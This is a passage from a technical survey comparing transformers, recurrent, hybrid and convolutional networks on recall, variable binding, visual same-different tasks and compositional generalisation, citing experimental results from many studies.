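Ordinary training doesn't produce this ability. They trained a transformer and four linear-attention models, each with about 340 million parameters, on the same 15 billion tokens of text. When a 2,048-token passage began to repeat, the transformer predicted 95.4% of the repeated tokens correctly, while DeltaNet, one of the linear-attention models, predicted 56%. With a 4,096-token passage, DeltaNet did hardly better than when it had not been given the passage beforehand. After further training on copying, it predicted 99.8% correctly at that length with the same state size, but its accuracy on passages it had not just been given fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

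Normal text provides little training signal for recall, since only 1.7% of tokens in their data were recall tokens. The linear models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than the transformer's on these tokens, and between 0.02 lower and 0.04 higher on all others. When these differences are weighted by the number of tokens, recall accounts for only about 7% to 20% of the gap for three of the models. The fourth, Kimi Delta Attention, had a lower overall loss than the transformer. Arora and colleagues' figure of 82% is higher partly because a larger share of their tokens were recall tokens, but the difference also means that their figure applies to the gated convolutions of 2023, not to alternatives to attention in general.

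The linear models' remaining weakness is narrow. Their loss exceeded the transformer's most, by 0.52 to 0.85, when a rare word reappeared at least 512 tokens later after the same preceding word. When the preceding word was different, the gap was at most 0.20. In another test, the researchers gave the models a document in which the answer to a question had been replaced. When asked the question normally, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When the prompt ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, they gave it 73.8% and 60.3% of the time. Attention's advantage is therefore clearest when the model can match exact words, as an induction head does.

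Lindqvist and Orvieto then added repeated sentences to the training text and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. When they did this for the last fifth of training, all four linear models matched the normally trained transformer on distant recall tokens. The linear models' general predictions became slightly worse, and transformers also improved with this training, so it doesn't make the two designs equal. But the result shows that part of the gap comes from what the linear models learn to do with their state rather than from its size.

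Better update rules help too. *Memory by Design* (2026) introduces one that improves recall over two strong recurrent models, though attention still does best.

### A few layers of attention

Hybrid models keep a few attention layers and replace the rest with layers that need less compute. Arora and colleagues put three attention layers into a gated convolution with about 350 million parameters. Its perplexity on recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 1.95, just below the transformer's 1.98, and its overall perplexity was 8.59, lower than the transformer's 9.44. Using attention only at tokens that had occurred before closed 85% of the gap on recall tokens. Using it at random positions didn't help at all in a model of this size, so the benefit came from using attention where there was something to look up.

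*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varies the proportion of attention layers. Raising it hardly changed general language modelling but improved recall, and with one attention layer for every three linear ones, most designs came close to or exceeded a full transformer. Newer convolutional models also keep some attention. The 7-billion-parameter models that *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025) trained on DNA sequences include five attention layers among convolutions of several lengths.

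Such a small number of layers may be enough because retrieval depends on very few heads. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which models answer with a letter. In a cut-down version of Llama-3.1-8B, one head gathers the content of each option at the end of its line, and another uses these summaries to retrieve the right letter. Switching off either head lowered the MMLU score from 66% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, but left scores on tests of knowledge unchanged. State-space models developed the same two-step mechanism, with less sharply focused heads. In a hybrid model, the attention layers took over the second step, and replacing a single such head in a pretrained state-space model with an attention head improved the model's retrieval.

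In the largest closely matched comparison, *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the transformer Olmo 3 with a 7-billion-parameter hybrid that has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. The hybrid reached the same MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of retrieval from long inputs, the hybrid scored 92.8 and Olmo 3 scored 95.8 at 4,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, with both models using the same method for extending their input length, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. However, three quarters of Olmo 3's layers can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaces exactly those layers and keeps the ones that attend further back, so the comparison shows only that recurrent layers can replace short-range attention.

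### The price of attention, and what it does badly

Attention needs a lot of memory for its recall. Merrill and colleagues calculate that at 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in a model of this size stores 512 MiB of keys and values, or 128 MiB if groups of heads share them. A recurrent layer in their hybrid stores 1.05 MiB at any length. A fixed state can also hold more than attention in the same amount of memory. The layer that retrieved 3,442 pairs has a state of about 130,000 numbers. An attention layer that stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token would reach that size after 64 tokens.

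Variable binding also requires skills other than recall. Merrill and colleagues tested one of these, keeping track of values as they are swapped, with programs such as `a,b,c = 1,2,3; a,c = c,a`, after which `a` is 3. A recurrent network remained nearly perfect over long series of swaps, while a transformer's accuracy fell quickly. The results were reversed when the task was to look up an entry in a long list. With 128 entries, the recurrent network got 68% right, where guessing gives 50%. Only the hybrid could reliably do both in sequence, using the final value of a swapped variable to find an entry in a list. The recurrent network's success with swaps depended on an update rule that can exchange two stored values. Without that rule, its accuracy after 128 swaps was 22%, about the level of guessing.

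These results are consistent with a theoretical limit. If a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track such swaps for programs of every length. Attention makes it easy to find a value stated in the text, but when variables keep changing, their current values may not appear there.

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) found a similar division in ordinary text. They compared a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, each with about a billion parameters. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had roughly the same average loss. But on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than the transformer's and the hybrid's. The recurrent model did better than the transformer on content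 words that didn't continue a repetition.

They also tested Olmo 3 and the 7-billion-parameter hybrid on a task similar to the binding tasks in earlier sections. The text links two entities to different attributes, continues with up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and ends with a question about which entity has a certain attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, whereas the transformer fell below chance at some intermediate ones. This counts against the idea that more attention always means better binding, but it doesn't show that recurrence alone binds better, because the hybrid also contains attention.

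## Convolutional networks and transformers on images

Text is a hard test for convolutional networks because the distance between matching words varies. On images, which they were designed for, the usual argument against them is instead that ResNets and other convolutional networks merely approximate functions, with less explicit computation than transformers. Taken literally, this doesn't distinguish the two, since every network in the comparison approximates a function. The claim becomes testable if it means that a convolutional network adds up many weak pieces of evidence rather than computing in steps that build on one another.

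### Short paths, small patches and texture

In 2016, Veit and colleagues supported this view by looking at the routes through a ResNet. Two residual blocks compute

$$y = x + F_1(x) + F_2\big(x + F_1(x)\big)$$

so information can get from input to output by four routes: around both blocks, through either one alone, or through both. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ routes. A ResNet with 110 layers has 54 blocks, and over 95% of its routes pass through between 20 and 34 of them. Removing one block from a trained ResNet cuts off half the routes, yet Veit and colleagues found that it barely raised the error. Removing a layer from a plain convolutional network ruined it. In the 110-layer ResNet, most of the gradient during training came from routes only 10 to 34 layers long. They concluded that a ResNet behaves like a collection of fairly shallow networks.

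This finding concerns residual connections, which transformers also have. Wu and colleagues' model, with 24 attention and MLP layers, has about 17 million routes. Short routes can also carry out an algorithm. The model in *Assign and Add* does this with two attention layers and one MLP layer.

In 2019, Brendel and Bethge built a convolutional network that scores each patch of 33 by 33 pixels separately and adds up the scores, so it can't use the arrangement of the patches. Its top five labels still included the right one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Standard networks, including a ResNet, made similar errors, which suggests but doesn't establish that they classify images in a similar way. The accuracy does show that a network can do well on ImageNet without relating distant parts of a picture. A high score there is therefore poor evidence that any network, including a transformer, computes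 step by step.

In the same year, Geirhos and colleagues showed networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by the texture, whereas people went by the shape. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with randomly replaced textures relied on shape. The preference for texture therefore depends heavily on the training data and isn't built into convolution.

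### What the circuits of InceptionV1 compute

The best evidence against the claim comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional network without residual connections. Olah and colleagues (2020) used its weights to trace how its units depend on one another. A unit that responds to cars gets its input from units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and the weights make it respond more strongly to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

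A simplified version shows how this differs from adding up patches. Let each part detector output 1 when it finds its part and 0 otherwise, and let the car unit compute

$$\text{car} = \max(0,\; \text{window above} + \text{body} + \text{wheel below} - 2)$$

When every part is in place, the result is 1. If the windows and wheels swap places, only the body is still in place, so the result is 0. A network that only adds up the evidence from each patch would give both pictures the same score.

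InceptionV1 therefore has composition, because it builds complex detectors out of simpler ones in a particular arrangement. It also has reuse, because the same edge detectors contribute to detecting wheels, faces and buildings. These properties are typical of programs and don't fit the idea of a network that only accumulates weak evidence.

In programming terms, the car circuit computes with constants and does not attach values to variables at run time. The place below the car body is a little like a role that many different wheels can fill. But the car unit outputs a single number, which is the same for a black wheel and a silver one, so later layers cannot use "the wheel of this car" to retrieve the colour. Other units may still record the colour at that location. As in any convolution, the car unit also reads from the wheel unit at the same offset in every picture.

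Olah and colleagues chose which circuits to trace, so their work doesn't show how much of the network's accuracy depends on circuits like this one. Circuits can also use texture. The network's dog-head detector takes input from a fur detector as well as from detectors for eyes, snouts and tongues.

Convolutional networks and transformers also both build up from simple features to complex ones. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels the units of a ResNet-50 and several vision transformers by the concepts they respond to. The overall trend is very similar in both kinds of network, from colours in early layers to objects in late ones, but in the middle layers the ResNet has more units for textures and the transformers have more for objects.

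### Same or different

Deciding whether a picture contains two identical shapes is a visual version of telling CC from CD. The shapes can appear anywhere, so the network has to compare two places, and the distance between them varies from picture to picture.

Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine small convolutional networks on 23 visual puzzles. The networks did worse on every puzzle about identical shapes than on the puzzles about spatial arrangement. To rule out differences between the pictures as the cause, the researchers then used the same pictures for both kinds of task. Each picture contained two small patterns of black and white squares, and a network had to report either whether the patterns matched or whether they lay side by side. It learned the arrangement task immediately in every run. On the matching task,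 when the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, accuracy stayed at chance in over half of the runs, even after 20 million training images.

Making the patterns larger did not hurt performance, although there are only 512 possible patterns of 3 by 3 squares and about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ of 7 by 7. A network that memorised patterns should have done worse on the larger ones. Ricci and colleagues suggest that it learned "subtraction templates" instead. A template is a filter with a positive region and a negative region a fixed distance apart, so identical patterns in the two regions cancel out. It works for any pattern, but only for one relative arrangement. If patterns of 4 by 4 pixels can be placed anywhere that they don't overlap, a picture 60 pixels wide allows 6,360 relative arrangements and one 180 pixels wide allows 62,280.

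Gated convolutions have the same limitation with text, where each filter can test for a match at only one distance. The researchers inferred the templates from the pattern of failures and did not look for them in the weights. They report that the difficulty disappeared when the two items arrived in separate input channels, so the comparison seems easy once something else has separated the items.

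Later work shows that convolutional networks do not always fail in this way. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. When trained from random weights, both stayed at chance on squiggly outlines. Both did very well on new squiggles if they had first been trained on 400 million images with CLIP, a method that matches images with their captions.

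A stricter test is to fine-tune the network on one type of object and test it on others. The table gives average accuracy on the three other types.

| Fine-tuned on | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 83.9% | 97.8% |
| Handwritten characters | 88.9% | 82.0% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 76.7% | 68.5% |
| Photographs of objects | 67.6% | 72.6% |

Each network scores higher in two of the four rows, and the averages are 79.3% for the ResNet and 80.2% for the transformer. Tartaglini and colleagues emphasise the transformer's 97.8%, which is clearly the best single result. The transformer's advantage is more convincing on realistic 3D scenes, where the same object can appear from different angles. Without further training, the transformer reached 80% to 90% on these scenes, while the ResNet did not generalise consistently. The transformer also had 86 million parameters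 and the ResNet 23 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

The transformer trained from scratch relied on colour as a shortcut. It scored 92.9% on coloured shapes, but only 66.2% on grey versions and 62.6% on plain silhouettes. When two objects shared a colour but had different shapes and textures, it classified them as the same 86% of the time. The ResNet trained from scratch showed no such bias towards colour or texture. CLIP training reduced the transformer's bias but did not remove it.

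A small convolutional network can learn the relation too, given a different training method. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, used networks with the design that had failed in the earlier studies and ten types of shape. With ordinary training, most results were close to chance, even on new pictures of familiar types. They then trained the same networks on the same pictures with meta-learning, which minimises

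$$\sum_t L_t\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta)\big)$$

where $t$ runs over the types of shape. Ordinary training looks for weights that already do well on every type. Meta-learning looks for starting weights $\theta$ that do well *after* a small step of further training on one type. When the researchers left out one type of shape and tested on it, a network with six convolutional layers reached about 95% or more for seven of the ten types.

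Before the network answered questions about a new type of shape, it could adjust its weights on 4 to 10 labelled examples of that type. This is a weaker form of generalisation than applying a rule to unfamiliar shapes straight away. But the architecture and the training pictures were the same in both conditions, so the earlier failures had more to do with what ordinary gradient descent finds than with what convolutions can represent.

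Tartaglini and colleagues think that transformers may do better because attention can compare distant parts of an image from the first layer on. They cite *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), which found that vision transformers compare whole objects directly, however far apart they are.

### Which patches belong together

A vision transformer uses patches of the image as tokens, and each patch can usually attend to every other. This allows routing much like that in text. For example, *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) shows attention layers that attend to the pixels the model has to copy, in a vision transformer that solves puzzles on coloured grids.

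An object usually covers several patches, so the model has to work out which ones belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a simple classifier to decide this from the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches:

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the score to the range from 0 to 1. A classifier that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. On DINOv2-Large, a model that learns without labels by matching different views of the same picture, the trained classifier was right 90.2% of the time. It reached 84.2% on a transformer trained with ImageNet labels and 82.9% on CLIP. On MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches, it reached 76.3%, slightly less than the 77.2% from a single distance threshold. The architecture was essentially the same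 in each case, so attention alone doesn't produce this grouping.

The researchers also made a picture with two identical red cars, a similar red car and a red boat. In DINOv2's middle layers, the classifier could tell the identical cars apart, but in later layers it increasingly grouped all the cars together. Li and colleagues prove that two identical patches can differ only through their position vectors, so position has to provide the initial tag that distinguishes them. The model also represents position less precisely in its late layers, around where the classifier groups the cars together.

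It is less clear how much the model uses this information. The correlation between the classifier's scores and the next layer's attention weights was 0.16 in one middle layer and 0.20 in another, which accounts for at most 4% of the variation in attention. When the researchers shuffled the part of each vector that the classifier reads, a standard score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they gave every patch its object's average for that part, the score rose to 37.0%. But shuffling could lower the score for other reasons, and the averages used the objects' correct outlines, which the model did not have. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

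Their overall accuracy also conceals a limit on distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, looked only at pairs of patches from the same object. The classifier got 97.5% of them right for objects that cover 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% for those that cover 64 or more. The probability that it calls two such patches the same object falls with their distance $d$ roughly as

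$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

For DINOv3, a newer model, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43 on everyday photographs. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 apart. The classifier had trained on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so 0.44 means it leaned slightly towards "different". Although attention can connect distant patches, these models don't seem to have learned to mark all parts of a large object as belonging together.

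The classifier also had more trouble separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. The gap was 12 to 13 percentage points, about twice what the similarity of the vectors alone would predict. This suggests that some of the apparent binding is information about the class of object a patch shows. Singal puts more weight on this effect than on the decline with distance, noting that some decline is unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to look alike.

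Similarity and distance are not the whole explanation. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) used pictures with two identical blobs, so that colour and texture could not reveal which patches belonged together. They found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly from one patch to its neighbour when an outline continues across the border between them. Replacing the outputs of five such heads with average ones often made the classifier worse on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. These heads route information, but quite locally, and a convolution could also learn to detect an edge that continues into the next patch.

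### Which features belong to which object

Besides grouping patches, a model must represent which colour belongs to which shape. A picture with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a red circle and a blue square. Smolensky's outer products solve this problem for roles and fillers. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model's vectors distinguish pictures like these two.

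Let $O$ be the list of objects in a picture, $F$ the list of features that occur in it, and $Z$ the model's representation. The binding information is

$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects in bits and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. If the two pictures above are equally likely, a model that records only the features has 0 bits of binding information, and one that keeps them apart has 1 bit.

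The researchers tested DINOv2-Large on pictures with 18 objects each, where every object had one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. A picture contained 39.9 bits of information about its objects, including 7.0 bits that specified only which colours and shapes occurred. A classifier given the model's summary token, a single vector for the whole picture, recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%), while one given all the patch vectors recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%).

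The figure for the patches is less impressive than it looks, because even the raw pixels contain 100% of the binding information by this definition, since they determine which objects are present. The more important measure is how easily a classifier can extract that information. The objects in these pictures don't overlap, so each object's colour and shape are in the same place, which the classifier finds using attention. A convolutional network also keeps a vector for each location and might do equally well. These studies of binding all concern vision transformers, so they don't establish that convolutional networks lack the ability.

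The summary token is more revealing, because one vector has to represent 18 objects. A linear classifier recovered only 14.3% of its binding information, and 0.8% once Huang and colleagues subtracted what the features alone explain. If the token contained a full sum of outer products of colours and shapes, a linear classifier could identify every object, so the model must store the objects in some other form. A classifier that multiplies pairs of components recovered 44.9%, and only slightly less when all the red objects had to share one set of weights and all the squares another. Much of the information therefore lies in how a colour part and a shape part of the vector combine, and the classifier could use it for combinations that it had not trained on.

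Binding information also fell when objects hid one another. In pictures of simple 3D objects, lowering the camera made the objects overlap more and reduced the share a classifier could recover beyond the features from 58.7% to 45.0%. As with the patch classifier, these measurements show what information is available in the vectors, not what the model uses.

### Comparisons at matched data and compute

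If attention gives transformers a general advantage on images, that advantage should remain when transformers and convolutional networks get the same data, training methods and computation. The original vision transformer seemed to have an advantage only with enough data. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), it began to outperform a ResNet as the pretraining dataset grew, and needed less computation to reach its best results.

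Part of that advantage came from newer training methods. In 2022, Liu and colleagues changed a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin, a transformer that uses attention within small windows of the image. Modern training methods alone raised the ResNet's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The final design, ConvNeXt, uses larger convolutions and fewer normalisation steps but no attention. Its smallest version reached about 82%, slightly more than a Swin of similar size.

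In 2023, *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* tested whether transformers outperform convolutional networks when both have far more data. Smith and colleagues trained NFNets, descendants of ResNets, on about four billion labelled images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, these networks matched vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy. The comparison relies on published figures, so the training methods may have differed, but it is still strong evidence against a large advantage for attention in classifying photographs.

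*A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks did better than ordinary vision transformers in earlier studies when both were trained from scratch or had little pretraining data. The usual explanation is that convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in the picture, whereas a transformer has to learn much of this. The experiments on identical shapes fit this explanation. Trained from scratch on 6,400 pictures, the vision transformer was at most 5 points above chance on half of the tasks, while the ResNet beat chance on all but one.

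Transformers seemed to have a clearer lead on changed inputs, such as drawings or corrupted photographs of familiar objects. In 2021, Bai and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer of similar size, using matched training. The ResNet was just as robust to deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, but the transformer coped better with unfamiliar kinds of picture, which Bai and colleagues attributed largely to attention. A year later, Wang and colleagues built convolutional networks without attention that were at least as robust as transformers. They cut the picture into patches at the start, enlarged the convolution kernels, and left out some of the activation and normalisation layers. Attention may have helped in the earlier comparison, but it isn't necessary for this kind of robustness.

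Transformers do worse than convolutional networks on some elementary visual tasks. *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether networks can read quantities from the basic elements of charts, such as positions, directions and shading. The paper reports that the transformers trailed the convolutional networks in an earlier study by 6%, although the order of task difficulty for the transformers was closer to that for people. Swin was the best of the transformers, but it did poorly when elements changed width or moved in ways not seen in training, as a convolutional network had in the earlier study.

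## Whether binding is what improves generalisation

Interchange interventions can show that a binding circuit produces a model's answers, even on inputs it never trained on. They can't show that transformers generalise better than other networks because of such circuits. That would take a comparison with a network that lacks binding but is otherwise equal. Most comparisons differ in other ways too, which leaves at least four rival explanations:

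1. Transformers may have had more data. The more text a model has read, the fewer test questions are really new to it.
2. They may be easier to train. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits modern hardware, while an older recurrent network has to go through them in order. The same budget therefore pays for more training.
3. They may do better because they are larger. Networks of most types improve with size, and the best-known large models are transformers.
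4. Attention may suit language in a narrower way. Copying from earlier in a text improves predictions but needn't help the model apply a rule to new cases.

Comparisons at equal data or compute remove some of these differences. In these comparisons, attention did better at recalling information from text, but had little or no advantage on several small reasoning tasks and on photographs. So we can't assume that attention has a general advantage and then explain it by binding.

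### Removing and replacing induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads, besides copying repeated text, play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. If so, switching these heads off should impair in-context learning.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) switches off the strongest induction head in each of eight small language models and measures how well the model still completes copied sequences. In three of the models, this did more damage than switching off any of 24 random heads. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or statistically insignificant. Switching off the MLP layer at the same depth did about as much damage as switching off the head, or more. The results support a causal role for induction heads in copying, but the experiment didn't test more abstract kinds of in-context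 learning.

Models can also look things up by meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens and handle tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers switched off the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Literal matching is therefore vital for copying nonsense, but the word-copying heads may matter more for tasks that depend on meaning.

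*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) takes a different approach, giving models with 1.7 billion parameters a separate component for copying. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models, even though the rest of the network contained only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. So copying machinery improves copying, and it doesn't have to consist of many induction heads. The copying result doesn't show whether this machinery also helps with new rules or new combinations.

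### Choosing an operation

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, propose that attention helps transformers recombine what they have learned, but for a reason other than binding. A single head applies the same matrix to everything it copies. A layer with several heads is more flexible, because the vector that position $i$ receives from position $j$ is

$$W_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad W_{ij} = \sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij}\, W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}$$

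where $h$ runs over the heads. The attention weights therefore determine what the layer does to $x_j$ as well as how much of it to copy. Suppose one head passes vectors on unchanged and another reverses their sign. With weights of 1 and 0 the layer copies $x_j$, and with weights of 0 and 1 it copies $-x_j$. The same two heads can then serve for both addition and subtraction. (A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network, as the attention weights do here.)

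To test whether this matters, Schug and colleagues strengthened the mechanism. They started from linear attention and inserted a nonlinear step:

$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij} W_O^{(h)}\Big) \max\Big(0,\; \sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij} W_V^{(h)} x_j\Big)$$

Here $a^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention score, rescaled across the heads instead of across positions. This design, which they call HYLA, has no extra parameters.

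One of their two tasks uses fuzzy logic, where variables have values between 0 and 1, "and" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger one, and "not $x$" is $1-x$. For $x=0.9$ and $y=0.2$, the term "$x$ and not $y$" is min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8. Each function joins several terms with "or", and the network has to infer the function from worked examples in the input. The test functions combine terms that occurred in training but never together.

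The other task, SRAVEN, is a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. The network receives eight panels of a three-by-three grid, each containing four numbers, and has to predict the four numbers in the last panel. The numbers in a row follow four rules, such as "add 1 each time" or "the third is the sum of the first two". The network also has to determine which numbers belong together, because their order differs between columns. Training leaves out a quarter of the combinations of rules.

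The table gives the results on new combinations. For fuzzy logic, the measure is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Network | Fuzzy logic ($R^2$) | SRAVEN (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.63 | 57% |
| Linear attention | 0.60 | 56% |
| HYLA | 0.81 | 69% |
| HYLA without the nonlinear step | 0.85 | 57% |
| HYLA without the rescaling | 0.81 | 63% |
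| Ordinary attention with expert routing | 0.64 | 58% |
| Linear attention with expert routing | 0.60 | 64% |

The networks with expert routing replace each MLP layer with several smaller ones and send each token to only some of them. This helped linear attention on SRAVEN but made little difference otherwise.

HYLA's advantage over ordinary attention is 0.18 on fuzzy logic and 13 percentage points on SRAVEN. Each figure averages three runs, and the fuzzy-logic gain is only about twice its standard error, so the SRAVEN result is more reliable. Schug and colleagues attribute the gains to the nonlinear step combined with the rescaling, but this explanation is less well supported than either result. Removing the nonlinear step erased the whole gain on SRAVEN, but HYLA did just as well without it on fuzzy logic.

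Other results fit their account better. The networks differed little on functions from the training set, so HYLA's advantage on fuzzy logic came mainly from generalising better. SRAVEN accuracy on new combinations fell noticeably when the network had only one head and so could not mix operations. A simple classifier could also predict from the attention weights which terms or rules a new problem required. But with enough data and larger networks, all three kinds of attention solved about 80% of the new SRAVEN problems, and none could handle fuzzy-logic functions made of unfamiliar terms.

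This is good evidence that the design of attention can affect recombination, at least when data are limited. It doesn't show whether binding plays a role, because HYLA changes what attention does with a vector, not how it links a name to a value. Ordinary attention is much better than linear attention at exact lookup, yet the two scored almost the same here, so better lookup doesn't seem to help on these tasks.

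### Modules for comparing and searching

Other researchers have built parts of the binding mechanism directly into the network. The Abstractor, which *Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (2023) introduces, changes what attention copies:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, s_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ still depend on a comparison of two items, but $s_j$ is a learned vector that contains nothing about the item at position $j$. The output therefore depends only on how the items relate. If the scores depend only on whether two symbols are the same, CC and AA produce identical outputs, so later layers must treat them alike. According to *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023), the Abstractor learns relational patterns faster than a transformer and generalises them better to unfamiliar inputs.

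This supports a causal role for matching, which is half of binding. It can't support a role for the other half, retrieving the value, because the module discards the values. The module could detect that the two `x`s in `x 7 y 3 x` match, but on its own it could not return the 7. Boix-Adserà and colleagues' addition of an extra number per head is a cleaner test of matching, because it changed almost nothing else and still greatly reduced the data their transformers needed.

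*Compositional Attention* (2021) addresses routing. An ordinary attention head pairs one way of searching with one kind of information to retrieve. If a task calls for three ways of finding an object and four properties to report, covering every pairing takes 12 heads. A network that can pair searches and retrievals freely needs only three searches and four retrievals. The paper reports that this design beat ordinary attention on a variety of tasks, including some with inputs unlike those in training. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites a related result by Zisman and colleagues, who reduced the data needed by networks that learn by trial and error from their input by building induction heads into them.

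Both results favour the causal claim, but the researchers designed these modules for tasks that seemed to need them, so we should expect the modules to do well there. Some experiments also change the training method as well as the architecture. *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (2019) gives a recurrent network an explicit memory of keys and values, which the network uses to look up the right response to each command word. But the network was also trained by meta-learning, so its success doesn't show how much the memory contributed.

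### Recombination without attention

If recombination required attention, fully connected networks should fail at it however large they are. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that they don't. They built tasks out of modules, each of which is a matrix $\Theta_m$. A task picks a few modules, gives each a strength $z_m$, and turns an input $x$ into

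$$y = \Omega\,\max\Big(0,\; \sum_m z_m \Theta_m x\Big)$$

where the matrix $\Omega$ is the same for every task. In a one-number version, module A might double the input and module B might reverse its sign. A task that uses A at strength 1 and B at strength 0.5 turns 4 into 8 − 2 = 6. The network receives $x$ and a description of the task, and the test tasks use combinations of modules that training left out.

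Networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units solved new combinations of 3 out of 16 modules almost perfectly. $R^2$ was 1.00 when the description listed the strengths or stated the task in words, and 0.97 when it consisted only of examples. Generalisation improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with larger networks. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

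One might expect a larger network to memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues prove that for a given accuracy, the number of units a general solution needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Storing every combination quickly becomes expensive by comparison, as there are 906,192 ways to choose 6 modules out of 32. The difficult part is multiplying $z_m$ by $x$, because a fully connected network has no built-in multiplication. Their construction uses

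$$uv = \frac{(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2}{4}$$

and approximates the squares with straight-line segments. For 0.6 × 0.5, this gives (1.21 − 0.01)/4 = 0.3. They leave open why gradient descent finds a general solution.

The result refutes the claim that recombination always requires attention, but it doesn't show that these networks generalise without internal structure. When a network generalised well, a linear classifier could recover the strengths of the modules from its hidden layers. When a network failed, the strengths were harder to recover, even if its input had listed them. The task also doesn't require binding by name, because when the description lists the strengths, the strength of module 5 always arrives at the same input unit, whereas the value of `b` in a program could be on any line.

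A transformer still needed fewer training tasks than the fully connected network to reach an $R^2$ of 0.95. Both had about 3 million weights, so the number of weights doesn't explain the difference, although the transformer does more computation per example because it applies its weights at several positions. Binding might be why the transformer needed fewer tasks, but so might the flexible choice of operations that Schug and colleagues describe, or attention's built-in multiplication.

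### What the training data cover

Training data limited recombination even in large networks. Redhardt and colleagues' networks failed if one module never appeared in training, or if the modules formed two groups that never mixed. In the second case, different target functions can agree on every training task but differ on the new ones, so no architecture can guarantee the right answer. Accuracy also fell when some modules appeared only rarely.

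In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly found that recombination in vision models depended on how many concepts and combinations the training data covered, rather than on the amount of data alone. In an earlier test on language, *-CFQ* (2020), recombination remained difficult at every training set size, though more data kept helping. These results weaken any explanation that relies only on architecture, as well as the idea that more data of any kind would be enough.

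Architecture can also affect how many of the possible inputs the training data cover. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), attention makes later components more likely to receive inputs they also received in training, because it reads from few positions and adds up what it reads, so order often doesn't matter. In *Assign and Add*, for example, swapping the two numbers doesn't change the MLP's input, so the 3,481 ordered pairs produce only 1,770 different inputs.

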